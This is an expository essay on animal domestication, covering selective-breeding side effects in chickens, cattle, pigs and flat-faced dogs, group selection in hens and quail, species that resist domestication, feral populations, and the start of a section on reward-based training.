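Early studies found attachment to human carers in dog puppies but not in wolf pups, and *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills* repeats this contrast. Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues challenged it in 2022 after testing 10 wolves and 12 dogs, all hand-raised and 23 weeks old. Like the dogs, the wolves preferred the familiar person to a stranger, and they seemed calmer when the familiar person was there. The capacity to become attached to a person may therefore be older than domestication.

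Wanting someone's company is different from wanting to help them. In 2006, Krista Macpherson and William Roberts tested whether dogs would fetch help in an emergency. Owners pretended to have a heart attack or to be pinned under a bookcase while a bystander was nearby, and no dog sought the bystander's help. The dogs may have realised the emergency was fake, or may not have understood that a stranger could help.

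In later experiments, dogs had a simpler way to help. Emily Sanford and colleagues (2018), in *Timmy's in the Well*, sat owners behind a door that a dog could push open and asked them either to cry or to hum. About half of the 34 dogs opened the door. They did so about as often for humming as for crying, but those that opened it were faster when the owner cried.

Joshua Van Bourg and colleagues (2020) shut owners in a large box with a lightweight door. None of the 60 dogs had been trained to open it. When the owner called out in distress, 20 dogs opened the box. To test how many knew how to open it, the team dropped food into the box in another trial, and 19 dogs got the food out. Of those 19, 84% also freed their owner, so many of the dogs that left their owner inside may not have known how to open the door. In a third trial, the owner sat in the box and calmly read aloud, and 16 dogs opened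 it. Most of the rescues could therefore have come from a wish to be with the owner. But the dogs whined and barked more when the owner sounded distressed, which suggests the distress affected them.

In all three experiments, the dog gave up almost nothing by helping. To test whether a dog would put its owner before food, researchers could let it choose between a box with its distressed owner inside and a box of food that it could open only once.

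## Harms caused by intensive selective breeding

Breeding has made dogs attentive to people, but selection for flat faces has also left many pugs and bulldogs with blocked airways, so they struggle to breathe. Selecting farm animals for meat, milk and eggs has also produced lame chickens, cows that are slow to conceive and hens that kill their cage-mates. The evidence for these side effects is stronger than the evidence for physical changes in the Novosibirsk foxes, partly because much of it comes from thousands of animals.

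### How selecting one trait changes another

The breeder's equation predicts the change in the trait that a breeder selects. A related formula, which *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* applies to beef cattle, predicts the change in a trait that nobody selected:

CR = i · h_x · h_y · r_A · σ_y

Here x is the selected trait and y is the other one.

- CR is the correlated response, the change in the average of y after one generation.
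- i is the selection intensity, the selected parents' lead over the population in x, in standard deviations.
- h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities.
- r_A is the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely inherited effects on x go with inherited effects on y.
- σ_y is the standard deviation of y.

Suppose that dairy farmers select cows for the protein in their milk. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a genetic correlation of −0.18 between protein production and daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period. The heritability of pregnancy rate is only 0.04. The other numbers here are invented: a heritability of 0.25 for protein, a selection intensity of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for pregnancy rate. Then

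CR = 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.18) × 20 ≈ −0.54 percentage points.

A farmer would hardly notice a loss of about half a point per generation, but after ten generations the herd's pregnancy rate would be more than five points lower. Equally strict selection for pregnancy rate alone would raise it by 1.5 × 0.04 × 20 = 1.2 points per generation. Low heritability therefore makes the damage slow, but not impossible, to repair.

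A negative genetic correlation can arise because the same genes affect both traits, or because the traits compete for energy. A cow that turns more of her feed into milk may have too little energy left for ovulation and pregnancy. Better feeding can ease this kind of conflict, but it cannot correct a gene that makes a faulty protein. High output does not always impair other functions. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* points to breeds and strains that sustain production, fertility and health in different environments.

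The formula leaves out the harm caused by inbreeding. When breeders use only a few parents, more of the offspring have related parents and inherit two copies of the same harmful variant. This can happen whatever trait the breeder selects for. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production*, attribute a number of genetic defects in beef cattle, sheep and pigs to selection for growth combined with inbreeding.

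### Lame chickens, infertile cows and stressed pigs

Over about fifty years of intense selection, the growth rate of broilers (chickens raised for meat) rose from 25 to 100 grams a day. For *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008) had trained vets visit 176 British flocks shortly before slaughter and score how well about 51,000 birds walked, from 0 (normal) to 5 (unable to stand). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% of birds scored 3 or worse and 3.3% could barely walk. Birds that score 3 or worse may well be in pain. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites experiments in which lame chickens chose feed containing painkillers, and others in which painkillers improved their walking.

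The survey included no slow-growing breed for comparison, so it can't show exactly how much of the lameness is due to breeding. But one of the two main commercial breeds walked better than the other. Flocks also walked better if they had more hours of darkness or ate whole wheat or broken feed pellets, all of which probably slow growth. Husbandry also seems to matter a great deal, since 8.5% of one company's birds scored 3 or worse at the first visit, compared with about 23% to 30% at the other four.

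A Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found no significant difference in leg disorders between types of broiler production. However, it examined birds that had died or that farmers had put down, so it doesn't show how well the surviving birds walked.

Fertility in American Holstein cows declined during 40 years of selection for milk yield that began in 1964. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* identified 234 regions of DNA that selection had probably changed, and 125 of them contained or lay near genes with known roles in fertility. This would be expected if some genes affect both milk yield and fertility, but it is weak evidence on its own because so many genes affect fertility that some would lie near almost any set of regions.

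The clearest case of a shared gene is RYR1 in pigs, which makes a channel that releases calcium inside muscle cells. One mutation makes the channel release too much calcium under stress, which sends the muscle's metabolism out of control and can kill the pig. If the pig reaches slaughter, its meat may be pale, soft and watery. According to *Genetic Variability of Loci Affecting Meat Quality and Production*, the mutation entered commercial herds through Pietrain boars, which breeders used to get leaner pigs.

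*A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports that selection for lean growth also favoured pigs that were more fearful, anxious and excitable. Breeding for meat therefore reduced the calmness that makes domestic animals easy to live with.

### Flat faces and blocked airways

Brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS) is a disorder of short-skulled dogs in which soft tissue blocks the airways. Affected dogs breathe noisily, sleep badly and cope poorly with heat and exercise, and severe cases can be fatal. Vets grade the disorder by listening to a dog's breathing before and after a three-minute run. Grade 0 means no sign of obstruction, and grades 2 and 3 count as clinical disease.

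Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, examined 898 dogs from 14 breeds for brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS) and compared them with earlier results for the three most popular flat-faced breeds. In the earlier study, only 7% of pugs, 10% of French bulldogs and 10.9% of bulldogs were grade 0, meaning they had no signs of BOAS. The rates for Pekingese and Japanese chins were similarly low, at 10.9% and 17.4%. Maltese and Pomeranians were the only breeds without clinical disease.

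Shorter muzzles, narrower nostrils and excess weight were all associated with a higher risk of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), but together they explained just 20% of the variation. King Charles spaniels breathed better than their very flat faces would suggest. In *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)*, Liu, Troconis and colleagues (2017) studied 604 pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs, and found that muzzle length did not help to distinguish affected pugs or bulldogs from healthy ones. Flat faces may still contribute to the disease, because nearly every pug has an extremely short muzzle and there is little variation to compare.

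### Muir's hens

Hens that share a cage may pull out one another's feathers and peck one another to death. Egg farmers commonly trim hens' beaks to limit the injuries. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, tried to solve the problem through selective breeding. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes his experiment, which began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. He housed each cockerel's daughters together, then selected or rejected the whole family according to how well the group survived and laid. For comparison, he kept an unselected line in single-bird cages.

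Yearly deaths in the selected line fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that had no cage-mates to attack them. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, because survival time doubled while the daily laying rate of living hens rose by about a third, from 52% to 68%.

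Some of the fall in deaths may have had other causes. Pecking is very sensitive to light, crowding and climate, and the unselected hens in single cages provide no evidence of whether conditions in the shared cages improved. A companion paper on behaviour, Craig and Muir's *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), compared the selected hens with unselected and commercial hens in the same kind of 12-bird cage. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) report in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* that the selected hens had significantly better plumage, which supports the view that breeding reduced pecking.

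In a popular account, Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Muir also bred a second line from the most productive hen in each cage, and after six generations these birds were violent and laid fewer eggs. The abstract of the 1996 paper does not mention this line. However, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel recall in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (2013) that selecting individual hens from the same base population led to more deaths and lower production. Their brief account gives no figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

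### Why it matters whether breeders score the bird or the cage

A hen's genes affect her own survival and that of her cage-mates. Ellen and colleagues add the two effects together to get her total breeding value:

TBV = A_D + (n − 1) · A_S

The total effect of a hen's genes in a cage of n birds is A_D + (n − 1)A_S, where A_D is their effect on herself and A_S is their effect on each cage-mate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hen in a cage of nine has genes that add 20 days to her own life and take 5 days from each of the others. Her total is 20 − 8 × 5 = −20 days. A breeder who scores individual survival will choose her, and the next generation will die younger. Scoring the survival of the whole cage would include the days her cage-mates lose.

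Experiments on Japanese quail, which also fight and peck, tested this more directly. Muir selected one line for the effect of each bird's genes on its own weight, and another for that effect plus the effect on its cage-mates' weight. After six generations, the first line was no heavier and its death rate had risen, while the second had gained about half a gram per hatch (figures from *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*).

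In the 2013 study, Muir and colleagues chose parents the same way throughout and changed only which birds lived together. Each cage held 16 quail, either from one family or from several. Quail housed with relatives gained 1.30 grams per breeding cycle, compared with 0.13 grams for those housed with other families, and fewer of them died (6.6% against 8.5%). An aggressive bird housed with its relatives mostly harms birds that share its genes, so its family gets a poor score.

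The size of this difference is close to what theory predicts. When breeders select on each bird's own record, the gain is roughly proportional to

r · V_T + (1 − r) · [V_D + (n − 1) · C]

Here r is the relatedness of cage-mates, V_D is the variance of birds' genetic effects on themselves, C is the covariance between those effects and their effects on others, and V_T is the variance of the total breeding value. In the quail, V_D was 24.6 and C was −1.2. With unrelated cage-mates, r is zero and the expression equals 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6, so harm to others cancels nearly three-quarters of the gain. V_T works out to about 223. With half-siblings, r is 0.25 and the expression equals about 61, roughly nine times as much. The measured difference was tenfold, but the match is partly luck because the team also used relatives' records to choose parents.

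Selecting individuals doesn't always favour aggressive animals. Ellen and colleagues cite a study of mink in which the animals that bit others more were also bitten more. A breeder who chose mink with few bite marks would therefore also be choosing gentler ones. Selecting whole families increases inbreeding because it leaves fewer families to breed from. Muir and colleagues calculated that giving the group's performance 20% of the weight would achieve nearly the best possible gain, with less inbreeding.

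### Why breeders continued

Lame broilers were still profitable. Knowles and colleagues warned that the changes most likely to reduce lameness would probably also reduce growth and production. A farmer who made these changes when competitors did not would have to charge more for chicken or accept a lower profit.

Buyers' taste is the main reason for these harms in dogs. Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026) report in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits* that nearly one in six British dogs now has a flat face, and that owners often put looks before health. Many owners also dismiss noisy breathing as normal for the breed. French bulldogs have been the most registered breed in the United States since 2022, according to *Owner Awareness, Motivation and Ethical Considerations in the Choice of Brachycephalic Breeds*.

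Breed standards, the written descriptions that show judges use, have also encouraged extreme features. In *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health*, Packer, Hendricks and colleagues (2015) blame the standards for leading breeders to select for looks that harm dogs. The British standards for bulldogs, French bulldogs and pugs changed substantially in 2009 to discourage extreme features, but the effect on the dogs remains unclear. One reason may be that most breeders don't breed for shows. In registration data analysed by Ilska and colleagues, about 95% of French bulldogs had no parent or grandparent with show success, and more than half had coat colours that the standard doesn't recognise.

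### New breeding goals, health tests and laws

Breeders have gone furthest in repairing harm that cost them money. A DNA test allowed pig farmers to remove the RYR1 mutation, which half of the pigs that arrived dead or dying at American packing plants once carried. By 2006, about 5% of dead and immobile pigs carried it, according to *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome*. These figures are shares of the affected pigs, so they don't show how far deaths fell, and many pigs without the mutation still collapse after handling. The mutation survives in a few local breeds. *Diversity across major and candidate genes in European local pig breeds* found it on 21% of the relevant chromosomes in the Krškopolje breed. If those pigs mate at random, about 4% have the two copies that cause porcine stress syndrome.

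Infertile cows are also expensive, but many genes affect fertility, so no single test could solve the problem. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility in their breeding index, the combined score used to choose parents, since 1994. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that the genetic trend for fertility in Nordic Holstein bulls has since risen. American breeders now select for daughter pregnancy rate. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* points out that cows can score well on it for several reasons. Some ovulate sooner after calving, while others show stronger sexual behaviour and so get inseminated more reliably.

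Breeding goals for most commercial lines of laying hens now include survival and behaviour as well as eggs, according to *Genetic architecture of backfat thickness in laying hens*. But Muir's results have been hard to match in commercial breeding. Ellen and colleagues describe a trial in which a company selected hens on how long their relatives survived in family cages. In two generations, the selected hens outlived unselected ones by 13 and 19 days, but in another they died 12 days sooner. The company had to choose parents before it knew how long most of the relatives would live, so selection was weak. Breeders also lack a good way to measure birds' effects on one another in large flocks.

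In 2019, the Royal Kennel Club and the University of Cambridge introduced an official breathing test for flat-faced dogs used for breeding. Ilska and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 results in May 2026 and estimated the heritability of the breathing grade at 0.21 to 0.49, high enough for breeders to improve it without crossing breeds. Between 16% and 20% of the results showed clinical disease, but this is a poor guide to how common the disease is in these breeds, because owners chose whether to have their dogs tested.

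In 2020 the Netherlands banned breeding from dogs whose muzzle is less than 0.3 times the length of the skull behind it. The average ratio is about 0.11 in pugs and 0.16 in French bulldogs, so hardly any purebred dog of either breed could pass. The ban effectively requires breeders to cross these breeds with longer-faced dogs, which many owners of flat-faced breeds don't want.

The British test is voluntary, and only about 1% of bulldogs and about 0.5% of French bulldogs and pugs have taken it. The rate is 10% to 19% among dogs whose parents and grandparents all had show success, but only 0.2% to 0.3% among dogs with no such ancestors, which make up most of each breed.

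## Species that resist domestication and animals that return to the wild

Breeders could change chickens, cattle and dogs so much because these animals already mated and raised young under human control. People have domesticated few large mammals. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of land mammal that weigh over 45 kilograms and live mainly on plants or a mixed diet, of which 14 had been domesticated.

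If no breeder could change the nature of the other 134 species, the success with sheep and cattle would depend heavily on the choice of animal. It could also depend heavily on fences, feeding and constant selection. Escaped domestic animals provide evidence on this, because they show what remains once people stop choosing the parents.

### Galton's and Diamond's requirements

Francis Galton's *The First Steps Towards the Domestication of Animals* (1863) collected travellers' reports of people raising wild animals as pets, including a tame moose that followed its owner's canoe along the riverbank and young monkeys that women in the Amazon carried on their heads. Galton reasoned that people had done this for so long, and in so many places, that every species had had a chance to be domesticated, so any species that was still wild must lack some trait that domestication requires.

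He listed eight conditions for domestication. The local people had to be hunters. The animal had to be common, hardy, useful, and fond of people and comfort, and it had to breed freely and live in herds. A pet seal in Shetland met several of these conditions. It caught its own fish, and when its owner dropped it far out at sea, it came home within days. But it pushed the children over and was of no use, so nobody tried to breed seals.

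When Galton restated the list in 1883, he left out the two conditions about circumstances, which made domestication seem to depend mainly on the animal. He thought people had already domesticated all the suitable species, and he took this as evidence of "the inflexibility of natural disposition".

Diamond listed six obstacles to domestication and argued that any one of them is enough to rule out a species, but most of them have an exception.

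| Obstacle | Diamond's examples | Animals that people bred anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A diet that is hard or costly to supply | Koalas, large carnivores | Mink |
| Slow growth | Elephants, gorillas | No clear case |
| Reluctance to breed in captivity | Cheetahs, vicuñas | Silver foxes |
| Dangerous temperament | Grizzly bears, zebras | Cattle, pigs |
| Panic when frightened or enclosed | Gazelles | Reindeer |
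| No herd hierarchy that people can take over | Most antelopes | Cats, hamsters |

Some of these exceptions are weak. Diamond was writing about large mammals, and feeding a mink on fish and meat waste is much cheaper than feeding a lion. Reindeer are a better counterexample. Galton reported that Lapp herders had to catch them with a lasso for milking, and followed them between the mountains and the sea because they could not make the animals stay.

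### Three routes into domestication

Melinda Zeder distinguishes three routes into domestication, according to how animals and people came together. *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller, 2014) uses her scheme to sort 32 species.

On the commensal route to domestication, animals move close to people to eat their waste or the pests that live on it, and the population grows tamer before anyone tries to breed it. Larson and Fuller put dogs, cats, chickens, pigeons and guinea pigs in this group, although Serpell disputes the case of dogs.

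The prey route begins when hunters run short of game. About 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent hunted sheep, goats and cattle by killing mostly young males and sparing females, which kept up the supply. They gradually took over the animals' diet and breeding. At Sha'ar Hagolan in Israel, people had severely overhunted cattle and pigs before they domesticated them. Pigs may also have come to villages to eat waste, so their route is uncertain.

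The directed route is the only one on which people set out to domesticate a species. They already have other domestic animals and can imagine what a new one would be good for. People domesticated horses, donkeys and camels this way, mainly for transport, as well as most small pets, including the hamster. All pet hamsters descend from one brother and sister taken from the Syrian Desert in 1930, so Galton was wrong to think that the supply of suitable species had run out.

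These routes to domestication have different requirements. A cat that hunts mice in a grain store doesn't need to live in a herd, and a wild sheep doesn't need to like people if hunters can control where it goes. The directed route, in which people set out to domesticate a species, is the closest precedent for deliberate alignment.

### Zebras and gazelles

Zebras are close relatives of horses, yet nobody has produced a domestic zebra. Diamond blamed their temperament, noting that they bite hard and don't let go. But the wild ancestor of the domestic horse is extinct, so he was comparing wild zebras with horses that people had bred for thousands of years. That comparison can't show how much calmer horses were before domestication.

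Lord and colleagues also argue that nobody has properly tested whether zebras can be domesticated. In the largest attempt, most of the animals died within a year without breeding, so selection could not begin. The failure shows that zebras are hard to keep, but leaves open whether their behaviour can change over generations.

Gazelles are a fairer comparison because they lived in the same region as the first domestic sheep and goats. Larson and Fuller report that hunters there spared breeding female gazelles, much as later herders did with sheep, but gazelles never became domestic. Their explanation, that gazelles lacked the necessary traits, comes close to restating the result.

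Some species may also have stayed wild because people lost interest in them once a more convenient animal was available. In what is now Libya, people penned and herded Barbary sheep, a wild African species, then gave them up after domestic sheep and goats arrived about 8,000 years ago.

### Cheetahs, elephants and otters

Cheetahs are easy to tame but hard to breed. Indian rulers hunted with them for centuries. The Mughal emperor Jahangir wrote that his father, Akbar, had kept as many as a thousand, but he recorded only one litter. Keepers had to go on catching wild cheetahs, so they had no captive-born generations to select from. Zoos have bred cheetahs since the 1950s, which suggests that earlier keepers failed partly because they did not know what conditions cheetahs need to breed.

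Asian elephants do breed in human hands, but very slowly. If R is the response to selection per generation and L is the average age of parents when their young are born, then

yearly progress = R / L.

The Novosibirsk foxes produced about one generation a year, and their tameness increased by an estimated 0.6 standard deviations per generation (R). If elephants inherited tameness to the same degree, their keepers selected as strictly, and a generation (L) took 20 years, tameness would increase by 0.03 standard deviations a year, and the first five generations would take a century. Keepers could not select that strictly, because a female elephant is pregnant for almost two years and usually has a single calf. A herd that bred from only its tamest fifth would soon shrink.

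For most of history it made more sense to catch a grown elephant and tame it than to breed one in captivity. Galton thought Indians did this and Africans did not mainly because of their surroundings, rather than because of the elephants' nature. He wrote that Ceylon's dense forests supplied timber for stockades and vines for tying up the captives, while much of Africa was too open for traps and had too little for a captive elephant to eat.

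Belyaev abandoned his experiment with river otters because few of them bred in captivity. Lord and colleagues point out that these otters came from a wild population unused to people, unlike his rats and foxes. This suggests that a history of living near people helps domestication a great deal. But we can't tell from one failed attempt whether the problem was the otters' nature or their housing, since wild foxes also bred poorly until fur farmers gave them better enclosures.

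Lord and colleagues found that nearly all the main laboratory species also came from populations that already did well around people. One common rat strain descends from animals caught at a meat company's dump, and researchers collected the first laboratory fruit flies from fruit on window sills. The most successful attempt to establish octopuses as laboratory animals lasted only three generations, and 85% of the animals died.

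### Were the lists fitted to the result?

Galton and Diamond knew which species people had domesticated when they wrote their lists, so it was easy to find a fault in every species that stayed wild and overlook the same fault in a domesticated one. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a huge wild ox, and pigs from the wild boar, which can kill a person with its tusks. If people had never domesticated either species, writers would probably cite both as obvious examples of dangerous temperament.

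Domestication of the same species can also succeed in one place and fail in another. Galton himself reported that wild North American turkeys died out in captivity by the third generation, although the ancient Mexicans had domesticated turkeys in large numbers. Larson and Fuller note that early domestication took place in only part of each wild ancestor's range. If their nature alone had been enough, people should have domesticated cattle and pigs in many more of the places where they lived.

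Penn Museum's *Wild Animals Ain't So Wild, Domesticating Them Not So Difficult* takes nearly the opposite view to Galton's. It argues that people can breed out the urge to fight or flee if they tame animals young and control which ones mate as adults. But the cheetah and otter cases show a major obstacle to meeting that condition, since keepers can't breed selectively when the animals don't mate.

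The lists still help show which species would be expensive to domesticate. Animals that grow slowly, panic in a pen or refuse to mate are expensive to keep, and people seldom keep them for enough generations to change them. This explains why so few large mammals were domesticated, even if the rest could have been changed. To test the lists properly, researchers would have to score wild species on them before starting new breeding programmes, then see which species changed.

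### Dogs and cats without owners

A feral population descends from domesticated animals and lives and breeds without human control. Lord and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a population is feral only once it has evolved to survive outside human-made environments. Most of the world's free-ranging dogs would not qualify because they depend on people for food, even though nobody chooses their mates. These dogs are a poor test of what happens without people, because living near people still favours dogs that can tolerate them.

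Lord and colleagues estimate that populations making up about 98% of all cats also need a human environment. Researchers who ran camera traps over 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms saw cats only at farms still in use.

In Australia, however, cats live in the remote Gibson Desert, though at much lower densities. Lord and colleagues think they can live there because they have no natural competitors. Cats may therefore have become independent there because their surroundings changed, with little change in the cats themselves. They also had fewer domesticated traits to lose than most livestock. *Cranial volume and palate length of cats* notes that until recently, people selected cats for little besides docility.

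Lord and colleagues point out that barn cats and pets can belong to the same population, so a barn cat may run from strangers because nobody handled it as a kitten, rather than because it has lost its domestication.

### Brain size in dingoes, pigs and mink

Wilkins and colleagues reported that animals that returned to the wild kept their small brains for up to 40 generations. Later studies have found exceptions. The figures below, all relative to body size, come from *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* (2024), *Getting Back to Nature* (2019) and *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues, 2023).

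| Feral population | Time in the wild | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos pigs | About 100 years | 30% smaller than in wild boar |
| Australian pigs | About 200 years | Still smaller than in wild boar |
| Mediterranean sheep | Thousands of years | Still reduced |
| Dingoes | About 3,000 to 8,600 years | Larger than in dogs of similar size |
| Polish mink | More than 40 generations | 7 to 8% smaller than in wild mink |

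*Getting Back to Nature* suggests that most feral animals have had too little time or lack the necessary genetic variation. Dingoes fit the first explanation, but the sheep and the Australian pigs do not. If a pig generation takes two years, the pigs have had about 100 generations, more than twice the minimum for the mink.

The dingo result is also hard to interpret as a return to larger brains. Dingoes descend from dogs that reached Australia long before modern breeds existed, and nobody knows how large those dogs' brains were. Dingo brains may have grown in the wild, or they may never have shrunk as much as those of the dogs used for comparison.

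The brains of feral animals can recover their size without recovering all their functions. Feral pigs on Sardinia have larger brains than the island's domestic pigs, and even than its wild boar. According to Pohle and colleagues, the part of the feral pigs' brain that handles smell has regained a high density of nerve cells but does not make some of the proteins that give wild boar their excellent sense of smell.

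Pohle and colleagues measured 292 mink skulls: 35 from wild American mink, 54 from Polish fur farms and 203 from feral mink in Poland. They filled the braincases with small steel beads to measure their volume, then divided this by the cube of skull length to allow for body size. Compared with wild mink of the same sex, relative volume was 23% smaller in farmed males and 29% smaller in farmed females, but only 7% smaller in feral males and 8% smaller in feral females.

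These figures mainly reflect a smaller body rather than a regrown brain. Farmers had bred mink to be larger. In males, the absolute volume of the braincase was almost the same on farms and in the feral population, but feral skulls were about 7% shorter. Because relative volume is calculated using the cube of skull length, this difference alone would raise it by about 24%, slightly more than the 22% increase the team found.

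The comparison is also limited because the wild skulls came from an American museum collection, and those animals may not closely resemble the farm mink's ancestors. Some of the "feral" mink may also have been recent escapees. *Methods for the identification of farm escapees in feral mink* cites a Danish study in which more than 80% of mink caught in the wild had recently left farms, though other researchers later questioned part of its method. Escapees in the Polish sample would make feral mink look more like farm mink, so the true shift towards the wild form could be larger.

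### The chickens of Kauai

The feral chickens on the Hawaiian island of Kauai have a plausible date of origin. Polynesian settlers brought red junglefowl there around 1200, and people released another 857 in 1939. Hurricanes Iwa (1982) and Iniki (1992) then destroyed almost all the island's chicken coops, and many domestic birds escaped.

Martin Cerezo, López and colleagues (2023), in *Population structure and hybridisation in a population of Hawaiian feral chickens*, used DNA from 23 birds to estimate when the two groups had interbred. The stretches of DNA from each group get shorter with every generation after a cross, so the team used their lengths to date the mixing to about 1981, with a range of 1976 to 1995. They assumed six months per generation, which means about 60 generations passed between the first hurricane and 2013, when the samples were collected.

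The feral birds are a mixture in other ways too. Most have the red and green plumage of junglefowl, but many also have white or brown feathers. A junglefowl cock cuts short the last syllable of his crow, while a domestic cock draws it out. The feral cocks' crows ranged between the two, and the cocks that looked more like junglefowl also sounded more like them. Their domestic ancestors include White Leghorns.

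Johnsson, Gering and colleagues (2016), in *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken*, searched the same 23 birds' DNA for signs of recent selection. Two methods agreed on 17 regions, and only five of these overlapped with regions that selection had probably affected during domestication. If life in the wild simply reversed domestication, we would expect most of them to overlap.

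Most of the selected regions also seemed to come from domestic birds rather than junglefowl. Two mutations that are universal in modern domestic chickens were still common, though not universal, among the feral birds, so natural selection had not quickly removed them. Some of the selected regions contained genes whose activity is associated with egg production, comb size or brooding. Farmers have reduced brooding because a hen that sits on her eggs lays fewer of them, but a feral hen's eggs won't hatch unless she sits on them.

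Johnsson and colleagues warn that they had no DNA from before the hurricanes, so they can't be certain that selection caused these patterns. Some of the regions might reflect older selection in the junglefowl. Still, feral and domestic birds differ from their ancestors in mostly different parts of the genome, which is good evidence against a simple reversal of domestication.

### Why becoming feral does not reverse domestication

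Once people stop choosing the parents, natural selection and genetic drift can move a population back towards the wild form, but neither can restore variants that it has lost. Suppose that a wild variant is on 5% of the chromosomes in a domestic herd and that N unrelated animals escape. They carry 2N copies of each chromosome, so the chance that none of them has the variant is

(1 − 0.05)^(2N).

If an ancestral variant makes up 5% of the copies of a gene in a domestic population, the chance that a random group of escapees lacks it is about 60% for five animals and 13% for 20. Once the variant is gone, only a new mutation or a cross with animals that still have it can bring it back. But many genes affect traits such as fear, so feral animals could also become warier through variants that their wild ancestors never relied on.

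Crossing with wild relatives can restore many wild variants at once, as it did on Kauai, but the animals may stay domestic if people keep selecting them. Lord and colleagues describe how the first pigs that farmers brought to Europe from the Near East bred so often with local wild boar that their descendants lost almost all their Near Eastern ancestry. The descendants remained farm pigs, and human control seems to have kept them domestic.

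Feral animals also face different conditions from those that shaped their ancestors. Feral pigs in Australia don't have to escape wolves, and feral cats in the desert hunt where no other cats evolved. People are still part of their environment, too. When conservationists release carnivores, captive-born ones are more likely than wild-born ones to die from encounters with people, probably in part because they are less afraid. Where people hunt feral animals, wary ones should therefore survive more often, and where people feed them, bold ones should do better.

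The studies of mink, pigs and chickens examined skulls, brains, DNA, plumage and calls, so they don't show directly how much inherited tameness survives. Galton quotes a nineteenth-century account that hints at some surviving tameness in dingoes. It describes Aboriginal hunters in south-western Australia who took pups from wild litters and raised them to hunt lizards. When food ran short, the dogs left to feed themselves, but they generally came back within days. People can hand-raise wolf pups too, so this doesn't show that dingoes kept a special tolerance of humans.

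A fostering experiment could test whether feral mink keep the tameness bred into their farmed ancestors. Researchers could give newborn feral, farmed and wild mink to foster mothers of the same kind, handle all the pups equally, and later record how each reacts to a person's hand. If the feral pups behaved like the farmed ones, their tameness would have lasted more than 40 generations without selective breeding. If they behaved like the wild pups, it would have depended on people continuing to select for it.

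## Training with rewards and with punishment

Training, unlike selective breeding, doesn't require animals to mate in captivity, so it worked even on the Mughal emperors' cheetahs, which rarely did. But the trainer has to start again with each animal.

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes that opened when a cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. Each cat scrambled about until it opened the box by accident. Over many trials its escape times fell gradually, without the sudden drop that would suggest it had understood the mechanism. Thorndike concluded that an animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a satisfying result, and he called this the law of effect.

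B. F. Skinner turned this idea into a precise method, operant conditioning, in the 1930s. A machine recorded each time his rats pressed a lever for food, so he could measure how often they pressed under different rules for reward. Two of his students, Keller and Marian Breland, used the method in the 1940s to train animals for shows and advertisements, though they found that instinct sometimes displaced what they had taught. Many dog trainers of the time relied on force. Konrad Most's 1910 manual recommended a good deal of compulsion, and police and military trainers still draw on it.

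### Four kinds of consequence

A trainer can add or remove something the animal finds pleasant or unpleasant, which gives four kinds of consequence. Most of the examples below come from *Does training method matter?* (Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues, 2020), which counted how often trainers used each kind in videos of dog classes.

| Consequence | What the trainer does | Example | Intended effect |
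|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reinforcement | Adds something pleasant | Gives a treat when the dog sits | More sitting |
| Negative reinforcement | Removes something unpleasant | Stops pulling the collar upward once the dog sits | More sitting |
| Positive punishment | Adds something unpleasant | Jerks the leash when the dog lunges | Less lunging |
| Negative punishment | Removes something pleasant | Turns away when the dog jumps up | Less jumping |

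"Positive" and "negative" here mean adding and removing something, not good and bad. Whether something is reinforcement or punishment depends on its effect on behavior. If a bored dog jumps up more often because its owner shouts at it, the shouting is reinforcement, even if the owner meant to punish. Vieira de Castro and colleagues wrote of "intended" punishment because they could see what the trainers did but not whether it worked.

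Trainers call a method aversive if it relies mainly on positive punishment and negative reinforcement. These two often come together, because an unpleasant thing has to start before it can stop. A prong collar, for example, presses on a dog's neck when the dog pulls and loosens when the dog stops pulling.

### Teaching a dog to press a switch

A trainer can't reward a behaviour that the animal never performs. Shaping solves this problem by rewarding successively closer approximations to the behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressing a wall switch takes five steps, and that a dog which has done the earlier steps has a one-in-five chance of doing the next. It would do all five by accident about once in 5⁵ = 3,125 tries. A trainer who rewards each step waits an average of five tries for the first success at that step, or 25 tries in all, plus some practice between steps.

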